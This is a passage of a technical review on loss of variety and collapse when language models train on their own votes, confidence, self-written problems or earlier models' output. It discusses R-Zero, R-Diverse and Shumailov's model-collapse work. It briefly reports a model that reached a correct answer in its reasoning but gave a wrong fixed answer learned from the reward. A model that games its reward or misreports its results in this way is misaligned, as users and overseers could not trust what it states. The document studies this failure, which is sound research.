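| Reward | Advantage of the correct attempt | Advantage of each other attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the vote | 0 − 1 = −1 | 1 − 30/31 = +0.03 |
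| True correctness | 1 − 0 = +1 | 0 − 1/31 = −0.03 |

This attempt would be the most useful in the group if training used an answer key, but training on the vote makes it less likely. If the model stops producing such attempts altogether, all the advantages are zero and the reward has no further effect, so the error stays, as in the fourth step of the opening argument.

The calculation shows that giving a fixed answer is one of the best strategies under this reward, but it doesn't explain why training leads to that strategy. Shafayat and colleagues suggest that on difficult problems, always giving the same answer is easier to learn than solving the problems consistently. A large supply of new questions also favours a rule that works on all of them.

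*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports similar behaviour in Qwen2.5-3B, which learned to answer "0" to science questions. For one question about a sugar solution, its reasoning reached the correct 68.4 grams, but it gave 0 as its final answer. The model could still solve the problem, but training on the reward had taught it not to report the result.

### Rewarding confidence

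Some methods use the model's confidence, instead of a vote, as the reward. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) lists several formulas for this. One rewards a response with the average log-probability of its tokens, so the reward is high when the model assigns high probability to each token.

This reward makes loss of variety the explicit goal of training. Leaving out the division by response length, the model's expected reward is

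Σ π(y) log π(y) = −H

where π(y) is the probability of response y and H is the entropy over complete responses. Maximising the reward therefore means minimising entropy, and the maximum is reached when the model always writes one response.

It also reinforces confident errors, as in the loops that Chen, Wang and Qu describe. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer with probability 0.6, the right one with probability 0.3 and a third with probability 0.1. If the reward is the natural logarithm of an answer's probability, the wrong answer gets −0.51 and the right answer −1.20, and the average reward is −0.90. Training therefore makes the wrong answer more likely and the right one less likely.

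He, Zuo and colleagues compared training rewards based on a model's confidence with rewards based on agreement among its answers. With every reward, performance rose and then fell. The timing of the collapse varied, and depended more on the model's initial tendencies than on how the researchers tuned the training. They argue that all these rewards strengthen the model's existing preferences, which helps only where its confidence matches its accuracy. They also propose a quick test of how much a model would gain from ordinary reinforcement learning, based on the step at which it collapses under such a reward.

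### Ways to delay or prevent the collapse

Shafayat and colleagues tried three remedies:

- They stopped training at the peak, using a small set of problems with known answers. Accuracy peaked at about the same step on every test, and holding out 1% of DAPO was enough to find it.
- They took votes from the original model once, stored the results and trained on those labels. Training remained stable and performed about as well as the changing vote did at its best.
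- They trained only on the easiest third of the problems. Accuracy did not collapse in three passes through the data, and it reached about the same level as training with true answers on the full set. Selecting problems by how strongly the original model's attempts agreed also worked, and this needs no answer key.

The second remedy removes the incentive to give one fixed answer, because the stored labels differ between questions and always answering "1" earns a reward only where the label is 1. But the labels contain all the original model's errors, so they can't correct a mistake that won the vote. The third remedy may only postpone the collapse. The reward quickly rose to about 0.9, which left little for training to reinforce.

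*Co-rewarding* (2025) also uses votes on rephrased versions of each question. In its experiments, voting accuracy stayed stable, while it fell sharply in three Qwen models trained with ordinary voting. But a model that gave the same answer to everything would also agree with itself on the rephrased questions, so rephrasing does not reduce the reward for this strategy, though it can make the strategy harder to learn.

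Small data sets seem safer. When Shafayat and colleagues trained a model on the 30 problems of a single AIME competition, it soon settled on one answer to nearly every problem, and accuracy stayed high. Once all attempts at a problem agreed, there was nothing left to reinforce. He, Zuo and colleagues also found no collapse on small sets, even when the model's initial preferences were all wrong.

Researchers still disagree about when training without an answer key works, according to *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026). The paper cites evidence that some reported gains came from spurious rewards or from contamination, where the model had already seen test problems in training. An early rise in accuracy therefore does not prove that the model learned from its own votes.

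A training loop can also run without human answers if the problem provides a way to check solutions. Many problems are harder to solve than to verify, so a model or program may be able to identify a good solution that the model rarely produces. He, Zuo and colleagues report preliminary experiments in which rewards based on this difference led to sustained improvement without the usual collapse.

### Repeated self-critique without training

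A model can also revise its own work repeatedly without changing its weights. In *The Mirror Loop*, DeVilling (2025) asked three small commercial models to improve their answers over ten rounds. The 144 sequences covered arithmetic, programming, explanation and reflection. Half relied only on self-critique, while the rest included one outside check at round three, such as a calculation or a factual check.

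The main measure was edit distance, the share of the text that changed from one draft to the next. Without an outside check, it fell from 0.193 in rounds one and two to 0.087 in rounds six and seven, a drop of 55%:

| Model | Rounds 1–2 | Rounds 6–7 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.143 | 0.023 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.172 | 0.071 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.265 | 0.167 |

Accuracy on arithmetic and programming stayed the same or fell slightly, so the models were not settling on better answers. In the sequences with an outside check, edit distance rose 28%, from 0.148 at round two to 0.190 at round four.

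DeVilling calls the shrinking changes a loss of "informational change" and concludes that self-critique without outside evidence tends towards repetition. The experiment gives only limited support for this conclusion, because the models were told not to add new information except at the outside check, and that instruction would itself make later drafts more alike. A draft also changes when someone supplies a new fact, so the increase in change at the check shows that the models responded to it, not that their answers improved.

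Chen, Wang and Qu cite more direct evidence from Huang et al., who found that language models largely cannot correct their own reasoning without outside feedback and sometimes make it worse when they try. Self-critique seems to work better when the task has explicit requirements that the model can check, such as a word limit.

### Ranking evaluators by reliability

Chen, Wang and Qu rank evaluators from most to least reliable:

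| Evaluator | Examples | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Formal verifier | Proof checker, type system | Applies to relatively few tasks |
| Execution | Test suite, compiler, benchmark | A faulty program can pass incomplete tests |
| Learned judge | Reward model, language model acting as judge | Limited by its own competence, and training can exploit its errors |
| The model's own signals | Confidence, agreement between attempts | Can reward confident or repeated errors |

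From top to bottom, the evaluators become less reliable but apply to a wider range of tasks. A proof checker accepts only valid proofs but cannot judge a story, whereas a model's reported confidence is available for any task. Chen, Wang and Qu report that the strongest self-improvement has come from loops with evaluators near the top, which they describe as a qualitative pattern across the papers they surveyed, "not a measured law".

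The pattern is plausible, but a comparison across tasks cannot isolate the effect of the evaluator. Proof checkers and tests are available mainly in mathematics and programming, which may suit self-training for other reasons. Shafayat and colleagues' results on DAPO are better evidence because the model and problems were the same, and only training on the vote collapsed.

Other results show that more than the type of evaluator matters. Lin's models declined even though real tests checked their programs. Votes stored from the original model were stable but votes from the changing model were not, although both belong to the lowest category of evaluator. A weak evaluator may do less damage if training cannot alter it.

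The ranking also covers only whether an evaluator accepts false improvements, not whether it preserves variety. KataGo trained by self-play with an exact evaluator, since the rules of Go determine who wins, but it remained weak against rings.

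## Models that write their own training problems

A model learns nothing from problems that it always or never solves, so a self-training loop with a fixed set of problems eventually runs out of useful ones. Proposer–solver training, a form of self-play, avoids this by having the model write the problems too. One copy of the model, the proposer, earns a reward for problems that another copy, the solver, gets right only some of the time. The solver earns a reward for solving them.

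Models that write their own training problems can also collapse by writing problems that are more and more alike. The solver then practises fewer and fewer skills, even though it may still give varied answers to each problem.

### One round of R-Zero

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, start with two copies of a base model and no problems at all. The proposer has only a fixed instruction to write a new, challenging mathematics question. One round works like this:

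1. The proposer writes a batch of questions, and the solver answers each one ten times. If p is the share of answers that match the most common one, the reward for difficulty is 1 − 2|p − ½|. This is 1 if five answers agree, 0.6 if seven agree and 0 if all ten agree.
2. Software groups questions with similar wording and subtracts each group's share of the batch from the reward, which cannot fall below zero. A question loses 0.2 if its group makes up a fifth of the batch. The proposer then trains on these rewards with GRPO.
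3. The updated proposer writes 8,000 questions, and the solver again answers each one ten times. A question enters the training set if between three and seven answers match the most common one, which becomes its label.
4. The solver trains with GRPO, earning 1 for an answer that matches the label and 0 for any other. The next round starts from the two updated models.

Nothing in this loop checks whether an answer is correct, because p measures only agreement among answers. Huang and colleagues argue that the lower limit of three removes many badly worded questions, since answers to those tend to vary widely. But a question with two possible readings could split the answers evenly and earn the proposer the maximum reward.

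Three rounds raised the average score of Qwen3-4B on seven mathematics benchmarks from 42.6% to 49.1%, and that of the 8-billion-parameter version from 49.2% to 54.7%. Performance eventually declined at every size tested, after the first round for the 0.6-billion-parameter model and after the third for the 4-billion-parameter model. Without the repetition penalty, the 4-billion-parameter model reached only 45.8%.

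### Absolute Zero and its Python checks

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses one model to both write and solve problems, and uses Python to check the answers. Its only starting data is a program that returns its input unchanged. Each problem consists of a program, an input and an output. The solver must predict the output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits several examples. The system runs every proposed program in Python to get the true answer, and rejects programs that fail, use certain risky packages or give different outputs on two runs.

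If s is the solver's success rate on a problem, the proposer's reward is

1 − s if s is between 0 and 1, and 0 if s is exactly 0 or 1

The formula gives the highest rewards to problems that the solver rarely gets right, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as favouring moderate difficulty. A problem with a 10% success rate gets a reward of 0.9, and one with a 50% success rate gets 0.5. R-Zero's formula would give 0.2 and 1 for agreement levels of 10% and 50%.

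Training raised the combined coding and mathematics score of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 coding model from 40.2% to 50.4%, which was 1.8 points above the best comparable model trained on human-selected problems. The 3-billion-parameter version gained 5.7 points, and the 14-billion-parameter version gained 13.2. On tasks like those in training, the smallest model appeared to level off, while the two larger ones were still improving after 200 steps.

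### How the set of problems narrows

Suppose an R-Zero proposer writes equal numbers of problems from four families. The earlier formula for the best policy under a KL penalty multiplies each family's share by exp(reward/β). With β = 0.2, and leaving out the repetition penalty, the result is:

| Family | Solver's answers that agree | Reward | Share of problems before | Share of problems after | Share of solver's training set |
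|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remainders | 5 of 10 | 1.0 | 25% | 83% | 88% |
| Counting | 7 of 10 | 0.6 | 25% | 11% | 12% |
| Geometry | 8 of 10 | 0.4 | 25% | 4% | 0% |
| Sequences | 9 of 10 | 0.2 | 25% | 2% | 0% |

The filter discards any question with more than seven matching answers, which removes geometry and sequences from the training set. The solver then gets no practice on either topic, even though it still has something to learn about both.

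The concentration on remainders need not last. Once practice has raised agreement on remainder problems to nine in ten, the proposer's reward for them is only 0.2, and counting problems bring the highest reward. The proposer then shifts to counting, much as a GAN's generator moves from cluster to cluster. If the solver meanwhile forgets some of what it learned about remainders, the reward for those problems rises again. The proposer can keep alternating between the two families while the solver never practises the others.

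A repetition penalty would help if it treated all problems in a family as alike. Without a KL penalty, the rewards would then balance at a mix of 67% remainder problems, 27% counting, 7% geometry and no sequences. But R-Zero's penalty compares only wording, so the proposer can avoid it by phrasing the same kind of problem differently.

### Problems that only look different

In *R-Diverse*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) found signs of this in R-Zero. The repetition penalty fell during training, which suggested that the questions were becoming more varied, but measures based on the skills the questions required showed more repetition. They call this "diversity illusion" and give two reasons. The penalty covers only the current batch, so the proposer can return to questions from earlier rounds. It also misses questions that differ in wording but exercise the same skill.

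One of their examples asks for the smallest positive integer n such that n is divisible by 3, n + 1 by 4 and n + 2 by 5. Other versions replace these divisors with 5, 7 and 11, or with 3, 5 and 7. The answers are 3, 20 and 54, but the same method finds all three. Two more questions use different stories about painting a row of houses so that adjacent houses have different colours. With k colours and n houses, the answer to both is k(k − 1)ⁿ⁻¹.

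R-Diverse measures how similar questions are by comparing the methods used to solve them. A code-writing model translates each question into a short Python program that would solve it, with neutral variable names in place of details such as apples or rabbits. A second model turns each program into an embedding, and R-Diverse compares the embeddings.

The system also stores the embeddings of questions from earlier rounds and penalises new ones that resemble them. The penalty is

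½ [m − 0.5]₊ + ½ [a − 0.25]₊

where m is the similarity to the closest stored question, a is the average similarity to all of them, and [ ]₊ replaces negative values with zero. A question with m = 0.9 and a = 0.35 loses 0.25, which is half of the maximum difficulty reward in R-Diverse. To limit forgetting, earlier questions also make up 30% of the solver's training set.

These are the average scores on the seven mathematics benchmarks:

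| Model | Method | Before training | After 3 rounds | After 5 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | R-Zero | 42.6% | 49.1% | 42.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | R-Diverse | 42.6% | 50.7% | 52.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | R-Zero | 49.2% | 54.7% | 53.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | R-Diverse | 49.2% | 55.4% | 56.5% |

By the fifth round, the smaller R-Zero model had lost almost all its gains. R-Diverse's average rose in every round, but the rise was steady partly because of the 2025 AIME competition, where the smaller model's score swung between 2.2% and 16.0%. Without that benchmark, its average fell slightly in round four before rising again. Such swings are still far too small to explain the nearly ten-point gap between the two methods.

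Li and colleagues also had GPT-4o compare each new question with the three most similar earlier ones. The share it judged to be duplicates rose from 71% to 84% in R-Zero and fell from 59% to 53% in R-Diverse. These figures are high partly because they told GPT-4o to count any two problems with the same core method as duplicates. The comparison may also favour R-Diverse, since its proposer was trained to reduce the same kind of similarity used to select the earlier questions.

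Both methods label questions by majority vote, so voting alone cannot explain why only R-Zero declined. Each repair also worked fairly well alone. After five rounds, the smaller model scored 49.6% without the memory component and 50.5% without the skill-based measure. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) describes R-Few, which instead uses a small amount of human guidance to limit the loss of diversity.

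### Filtering problems and anchoring rewards

In *Survive or Collapse*, a study highlighted in the survey by Chen, Wang and Qu, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) separate two possible safeguards: controlling which problems enter the training set, and tying rewards to real answers. They trained Qwen3-4B to predict the output of Python programs that the model had written itself. Their filter accepted a program only if it ran and gave the same output twice. Without the filter, any program in a readable format entered the training set.

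An anchored solver received a reward for matching the program's real output. An unanchored solver wrote 16 answers to each problem, and the reward for each answer was the fraction of the 16 that agreed with it. The proposer received a higher reward when the solver failed. Failure was judged against the program's real output if the proposer was anchored, and against the output the proposer had claimed if it was not.

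The researchers repeated the experiment in a small artificial language with 15 operations, where every valid program and input give exactly one integer. Accuracy on test problems was:

| Filter | Proposer | Solver | Python | Artificial language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | | 14% | 53% |
| On | Anchored | Anchored | 71% | 61% |
| On | Anchored | Unanchored | 67% | 63% |
| On | Unanchored | Unanchored | 67% | 60% |
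| Off | Anchored | Anchored | 0.2% | 50% |
| Off | Unanchored | Anchored | 0.6% | 58% |
| Off | Anchored | Unanchored | 0.2% | 38% |
| Off | Unanchored | Unanchored | 0.7% | 18% |

In Python, the filter mattered far more than the rewards. Without it, the training set filled with programs whose output depended on random ordering, how decimals were displayed, or side effects. Even an anchored solver could not learn from these programs. Unanchored solvers instead settled on shared wrong answers, as happens in training by majority vote.

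Pu and colleagues conclude that a strict filter is enough for stability under every reward they tested, and that no reward is enough without it. The second conclusion does not hold for the artificial language, whose programs cannot have ambiguous outputs. Without the filter, anchored solvers in that language stayed near their starting accuracy instead of collapsing. The test had only 150 problems, so small differences such as 58% against 60% mean little.

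The first part may not apply to other tasks. The DAPO problems in Shafayat and colleagues' experiment all had known answers, yet training on the model's votes still collapsed. Because the filter runs every program, even the unanchored models received some information from outside the loop.

With an unanchored solver and no filter, the Python model collapsed sooner when the proposer was anchored. Pu and colleagues suggest that an anchored proposer writes cleaner problems, on which the solver can more easily settle into agreement. In the artificial language, however, the run with an anchored proposer finished at 38% accuracy, compared with 18% for the run without one.

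The researchers also varied how many invalid programs passed the filter, with both roles unanchored. When 5% passed, the solver's agreement with itself rose well above its accuracy on training problems, but test accuracy barely changed, from 67.4% to 66.8%. Test accuracy was still 65.1% when 20% passed, but only 0.4% when 40% passed. In the 40% case, the average over a wider set of tests was 32.9%, slightly above its starting level of 31.3%, so that average alone would not have shown the collapse.

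The model stopped improving even with a strict filter. Late in training, fewer than 1% of the proposer's outputs entered the training set. In the fully anchored Python run, accuracy rose quickly for about 160 steps, rose more slowly until step 440 as the model reused old problems, and then stopped rising. Pu and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of new problems at the right difficulty. Loosening the filter did not help, and they suggest occasionally adding problems from outside. They did not measure how many skills the problems covered, so it is unclear how much of the shortage came from the proposer's problems becoming less varied.

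### Training the judge in the same loop

For tasks such as essay writing, the loop needs a learned judge. If the judge never changes, the solver may improve until the judge's scores no longer separate the solver's better answers from its worse ones. *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) therefore trains the judge along with the proposer and solver.

To avoid reinforcing the judge's biases, Chu and colleagues use pairs of answers where how each was produced suggests which is better. The solver's answer should be better than the proposer's answer to the same problem, because only the solver is trained to answer well. An answer built from solutions to smaller parts of a problem should be better than one written in a single attempt. Neither rule can be right for every pair, but both give the judge information that doesn't depend on its existing preferences.

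J-Zero improved for at least ten rounds, while the systems it was compared with, R-Zero and G-Zero, declined after two. On average, it beat them by 4.2 points on tasks with checkable answers and 8.0 points on tasks without them. Its proposer has the same kind of wording-based repetition penalty as R-Zero's, so that penalty's blind spots do not make an early decline inevitable. But although J-Zero starts with no training problems, it begins with an existing reward model as its judge, which brings in outside information about people's preferences.

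### Drift in conversations between models

Models can also become repetitive when they talk to each other. Chen, Wang and Qu describe this as drift into "topic-independent attractor states" and treat it as a warning for self-play. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026), which they cite, shows that conversations drift towards a model's characteristic manner, not towards the same subjects.

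Ko and Geiping ran 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics. In some, both speakers were copies of one model. They turned each response into an embedding and subtracted the average for its topic, which removed most of the effect of the subject. Conversations that began with similar embeddings moved towards regions typical of each model. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, often commented on the conversation itself. When different models debated, their final responses were on average 23.6% closer together than when each had debated a copy of itself.

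One of the paper's measures is weaker evidence of separation than it seems. The measure is the average squared distance between two models' final responses, divided by the spread of one model's responses, and any value above 1 is taken as separation. But the average squared distance equals the sum of both models' spreads plus the squared distance between their centres, so the score can never be below 1. Two identical groups of responses would score 2, and the reported scores ran from 1.50 to 4.08. The repeated runs are better evidence, since three random seeds led to similar regions and models still separated when they had no side to defend.

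Ko and Geiping cite an example of drift towards the same subjects from Anthropic's 2025 report on Claude Opus 4. In more than 90% of conversations between two copies of the model, the discussion moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to symbolic messages, a pattern that Anthropic called "spiritual bliss". *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024) passed texts repeatedly from model to model and found that the pull towards particular kinds of text was stronger when the task was less constrained.

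None of these conversations changed a model's weights, so a new conversation starts without the drift. Training on the transcripts could reinforce the tendency to drift, but the conversations do not show that it would. Their relevance to proposer–solver training also depends on the design. R-Zero's proposer writes each question from the same instruction, so earlier questions can affect later ones only through its weights. Absolute Zero's proposer sees examples of its earlier problems, which could lead it to write similar ones even before training changes the weights, although its instructions are to write something different.

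## Models retrained on the output of earlier models

The self-training loops in the last two sections score a model's attempts before using them in the next round of training. Models can also learn from the output of earlier models without any scoring. Developers collect much of their training text from the web, and earlier models wrote a growing share of it. Variety can fall even if nothing in this process favours one kind of text over another, because each model learns from a limited sample of earlier text and chance leaves some things out of the sample.

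### The experiment that made model collapse famous

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, published in Nature, tested this with OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta:

1. The first model trained on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles.
2. The researchers cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens, and the model wrote the 64 tokens to follow each block. This gave them an artificial data set as large as the original.
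3. The next model trained on the artificial text and wrote a data set of its own, and so on.

They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better. Meta had already trained OPT-125m on other text, and training it on the real articles lowered its perplexity from 115 to 34. When later generations saw none of the original text, the paper puts their loss at "from 20 to 28 perplexity points", which could mean that perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points or that it rose from 20 to 28. On either reading, the later models still predicted the articles far better than OPT-125m did before it was trained on them. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original text, performance fell only slightly.

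The samples look worse than these scores suggest. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model wrote about church architecture. The fifth generation listed languages, and the ninth listed jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

Shumailov and colleagues describe two stages. In early collapse, a model loses rare content. In late collapse, its output has little in common with the original data and usually varies much less. The experiment did not track particular rare facts or phrases, so the evidence for this order is mainly the paper's mathematics. The researchers did measure how probable later models' text was under the first model. Later generations produced more of the text that the first model was likely to produce, but also new errors that it would almost never have produced.

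The paper names finite samples as the main cause, and imperfect training and models too simple to represent the data as the others. In this experiment, the use of beam search to generate text probably also contributed. Beam search looks for the most probable continuation instead of sampling at random, so unusual continuations tend to drop out even before any are lost by chance.

### Losing variety by chance

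A toy model isolates the effect of finite samples. Each generation is just a list of modes and their probabilities. A mode's probability in the next generation is its share of N samples drawn from the current one. The variety, V, is the chance that two outputs from the same generation differ.

Two outputs of the new model are two random picks from the N samples. With probability 1/N, both picks land on the same sample, so they match. Otherwise they are separate draws from the old model, which differ with probability V. On average, then,

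V_new = (1 − 1/N) V_old

With N = 100, variety falls by 1% per generation and halves in about 69 generations. With a million samples, halving takes about 693,000.

Rare modes go much sooner. These are the chances that a mode is absent from the first 100 samples:

| Mode's probability | Chance of being absent |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.003% |
| 1% | 37% |
| 0.1% | 90% |

Once a mode is absent, its probability stays at zero. After one generation, most modes that had a probability of 0.1% are permanently lost, while V has fallen by only 1%. The results of a test that mainly measures typical output would hardly change.

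Eventually only one mode remains. Each mode's chance of being the one that remains equals its original probability, so a mode that starts at 60% takes over in 60% of runs. Averaged over many runs, every mode therefore keeps its original probability, even though each run ends with only one mode. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) argues that researchers should define collapse by what happens in a single run, because nobody can afford to train a large language model many times and average the results.

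Schaeffer and colleagues used the same toy model to argue that total collapse is very far off. The expected number of generations before only one mode remains is proportional to the sample size times the starting entropy. With about a quadrillion tokens of public text, they estimate that people could train trillions of models before noticing the onset. But rare content can disappear much sooner. Whatever the sample size, a mode expected to appear once in the sample has about a 37% chance of being absent from the first generation.

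The toy model also leaves out generalisation. A language model can produce phrases that were not in its training data. It can also generalise wrongly, as in the jackrabbit example, which the toy model could never have produced.

### Adding to the old data instead of replacing it

In the first version of their experiment, Shumailov and colleagues discarded the original text after one generation. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) compared this with keeping all the data. They trained language models with 9 to 125 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Each model generated a new data set of the same size. The researchers either replaced the old data with this set or added it to the old data, then trained the next model from scratch.

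When new synthetic stories replaced the earlier data, error on test stories rose with each generation for every model the researchers tried. When the new stories were added to the earlier data, error stayed level or fell. Part of the difference could have come from the larger training sets, so the researchers also tested a growing data set that was entirely synthetic. Performance still fell, though more slowly. The "real" stories in this experiment were written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the results show whether later models stay close to the first data set, not whether they preserve the variety of human writing.

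A simple case explains the result. Suppose each generation fits a linear formula with d inputs to T data points, and each data point contains random noise with variance σ². The first model's average squared error is

σ²d / (T − d − 1)

If new data replace the old, every generation adds the same amount of error again. If data accumulate, generation i supplies only 1/i of the pool, so its noise adds only 1/i² as much. The total can never exceed π²/6, or about 1.64, times the first model's error:

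| Training data | Error after 10 generations | After 100 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest synthetic data only | 10 | 100 | none |
| Synthetic data only, in growing amounts | 2.9 | 5.2 | none |
| All data so far | 1.55 | 1.63 | 1.64 |

These are multiples of the first model's error. The toy model of modes behaves much the same way. If each generation adds 100 samples to a shared pool, the jth batch lowers variety by only 1/(100 j²), and the pool keeps 98.4% of the original variety forever. But modes that the first 100 samples missed do not come back.

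Accumulation was less successful with images. Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained variational autoencoders, which learn to compress and rebuild images, on photographs of celebrities. The models ended up producing essentially one face when trained with replacement. With accumulation, they still produced men and women but no longer seemed to produce details such as glasses, and their error rose slowly. Rare features can therefore disappear while the average error remains moderate.

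Keeping the old data also does not guarantee stability for every kind of model. Barzilai and Shamir (2025), in *When Models Don't Collapse*, proved that accumulation keeps a model close to the truth even as the share of real data approaches zero, provided the model's probabilities change smoothly with its parameters and each round has enough samples. They also constructed models that break these conditions. In one case, the first generation is excellent but the second has a substantial chance of being badly wrong, even though all the real data is still in the training set. These examples are deliberately artificial, and Barzilai and Shamir think neural networks mostly meet the conditions, at least approximately.

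### Disagreement over realistic conditions

Schaeffer and colleagues consider it unrealistic to assume that synthetic data replaces real data, because developers don't discard existing data after training a model. They expect real and synthetic text to accumulate together, with training sets growing and improving in quality while the share of real text falls. Under those conditions, they predict that average error will not rise catastrophically. They do expect models to lose some rare content and some modes, but cannot say how much or how fast.

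Researchers disagree partly because they define collapse differently. Alemohammad and colleagues found that an image generator's error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. They called this collapse because the error had risen, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues read the same curve as evidence against collapse because the error had stopped rising. Schaeffer and colleagues make a similar point about an early version of Shumailov and colleagues' paper, in which perplexity rose, then fell and settled between 12.5% and 50% above the first model's.

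The reassuring results about accumulating data apply best to models trained on the whole web. Self-training loops are often closer to replacing old data with new. In the reinforcement learning described earlier, for instance, each update trains the model on its newest attempts and then discards them. A developer who wants the protection that accumulation offers would have to keep the old data.

### How much fresh data is enough

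The toy model gives an answer for the replacement case. Suppose that a fraction f of each new distribution comes from the original one and the rest from the N samples. Variety then stops falling at a floor, which as a share of the original variety is

[1 − (1 − f)²] / [1 − (1 − f)²(1 − 1/N)]

| Share from the original | Floor with N = 100 | Floor with N = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
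| 0.1% | 17% | 95% |
| 1% | 67% | 99.5% |
| 10% | 96% | 99.96% |

The floor depends roughly on f × N, the number of original examples per round, rather than their share. The percentages understate how much diversity is lost. If the original has 1,000 equally common modes, two outputs match once in 1,000 tries. At the 67% floor, they match a third of the time, as they would with only three equally common modes. The 96% floor is equivalent to about 24 such modes.

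News reports in 2026, such as Caswell's *The internet is full of AI slop* in Tom's Guide, suggested that tiny amounts of real data might be enough to prevent collapse. The claim goes back to a King's College London press release, *Scientists come up with way to overcome AI 'Data Cannibalism'* (2026), which said that as little as one outside data point prevents collapse "in all cases". The underlying paper, published in Physical Review Letters, makes a more cautious claim.

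The preprint of that paper, *Lost in Retraining* (Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi, 2025), studies exponential families. These are models in which the probability of an outcome s has the form

f(s) = exp(Σ θₐ φₐ(s)) / Z

where the φₐ are fixed features of the outcome, the θₐ are adjustable parameters and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. In each round, the model produces M samples, m data points arrive from outside, and training picks the parameters that make all of them most probable. With m = 0, the model collapses. With outside data, and M large, the parameters settle into a stable range in which each setting θ has a probability proportional to

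exp(−2m KL(q ‖ f))

where q is the distribution of the outside data. This holds only if the values have a finite total, and whether they do depends on the model and on q.

The formula does not include M, so one outside point per round can be enough however much synthetic data surrounds it. In the toy model, one fresh example per round keeps about two thirds of the variety, even beside a million generated ones. But every round needs a new point. If the same real example were reused each time, the toy model would eventually produce nothing else.

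A model that avoids collapse can still be much less accurate than an ordinary fit to real data. One of Jangjoo and colleagues' examples is the Poisson distribution, which describes counts such as calls per hour. Without outside data, the model's average drifts to zero and stays there. Adding one real count in each round prevents this collapse. But if the true average is 5, the model's average still wanders around 5 with a standard deviation of about 1.6, by their formula. An ordinary fit to 1,000 real counts would have a standard error of about 0.07.

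A prior, which builds in an expectation about the parameters, can sometimes prevent collapse without outside data. One did so in a simple model of magnets, but the prior tried in the Poisson example did not. Jangjoo and colleagues note that large neural networks work under very different conditions because they have far more parameters than classical statistics assumes. King's College London says the team still hopes to test its principles on neural networks.

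### What a filter can restore

Developers usually filter synthetic data before training on it, and a filter adds outside information even when it adds no new examples. In *Beyond Model Collapse*, Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) trained a network to calculate eigenvalues, a set of numbers that characterise a matrix. Its first-choice answer was within 1% of the truth for 20.2% of test matrices. When it produced 50 candidates for each matrix, at least one was that accurate for 60.4% of matrices, but choosing the candidate to which the network assigned the highest confidence achieved that accuracy for only 19.2%.

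A filter does not have to be perfect. Feng and colleagues prove this for a problem with two classes and unlimited data, where the generator labels a share p of examples wrongly. If the filter keeps a correct example with probability φ and a wrong one with probability ψ, a model trained on what remains becomes perfectly accurate when

p < 1 / (1 + ψ/φ)

The condition means that more correct examples than wrong ones survive the filter. Without a filter, the limit is 50% errors. A filter that keeps 90% of correct examples and 30% of wrong ones raises the limit to 75%. Beyond the limit, the model learns the opposite of the truth. A stronger model is not necessarily a better filter. When Llama 2 wrote news summaries, training on Llama 2's own selection of them worked better than training on Llama 3's selection.

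Over many rounds of retraining on filtered data, a model takes on the filter's errors. In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied a verifier that accepts data close to its own central estimate, which may differ from the truth. They prove for linear models that repeated retraining pulls the model to this estimate. A stricter verifier changes how fast this happens but not where the model ends up. Suppose the truth is 10 and the verifier's estimate is 10.5. Retraining improves a model that starts at 12, because its error shrinks from 2 to 0.5, but worsens one that starts at 10.1, because its error grows from 0.1 to 0.5.

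Filtering can bring large gains when the first model is poor. Yi and colleagues trained an image model on only 500 handwritten digits, then retrained it 40 times on its own output. With filtering, the digits became about as clear as those of a model trained on all 60,000 real images, but without it they degraded into a few blurred shapes. Chen, Wang and Qu rank evaluators by reliability and list model collapse among the failures caused by relying on weak ones.

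But a filter, like a reward, can act only on what the model produces. A filter that selects for quality can even speed up the loss of variety. Yi and colleagues cite a theoretical result by Ferbach and colleagues in which selecting outputs by reward moves all the probability to the highest-scoring ones.

### One theory for generators, agents and language models

The remedies so far all bring something in from outside the loop. Jingwei Chen (2025), in *Entropy-Reservoir Bregman Projection*, builds a general theory on this. Each round has three steps:

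1. The system produces m samples.
2. The samples are mixed with a "reservoir", a varied distribution from elsewhere, which makes up a share λ of the mixture.
3. The system moves as close to the mixture as it can.

The reservoir may be real data, a teacher model, human feedback or web search. In reinforcement learning, an entropy bonus counts as mixing in a uniform distribution. Chen presents collapse in adversarial image generators, agents and language models as the same process, which occurs when λ is zero.

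The collapse theorem only limits entropy to the logarithm of m, the number of samples, because m samples can contain at most m different outputs. With a million samples, the limit is about 20 bits, which still allows a million equally common outputs. Chen says explicitly that the theorem does not show a complete collapse to one mode. The toy model does reach one mode, but it does so through further rounds of chance losses, which the limit does not account for.

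With a reservoir, entropy cannot fall below λ times the reservoir's entropy if the system fits the mixture exactly. A 10% share of a reservoir with 10 bits of entropy guarantees 1 bit, the equivalent of two equally common modes. This guarantee does not ensure quality, since random text also has very high entropy. For imperfect fits, the proofs assume that the slope of the entropy function changes at a limited rate. Chen applies this assumption to ordinary entropy, but the rate has no limit as a probability approaches zero, which is what happens when a mode disappears.

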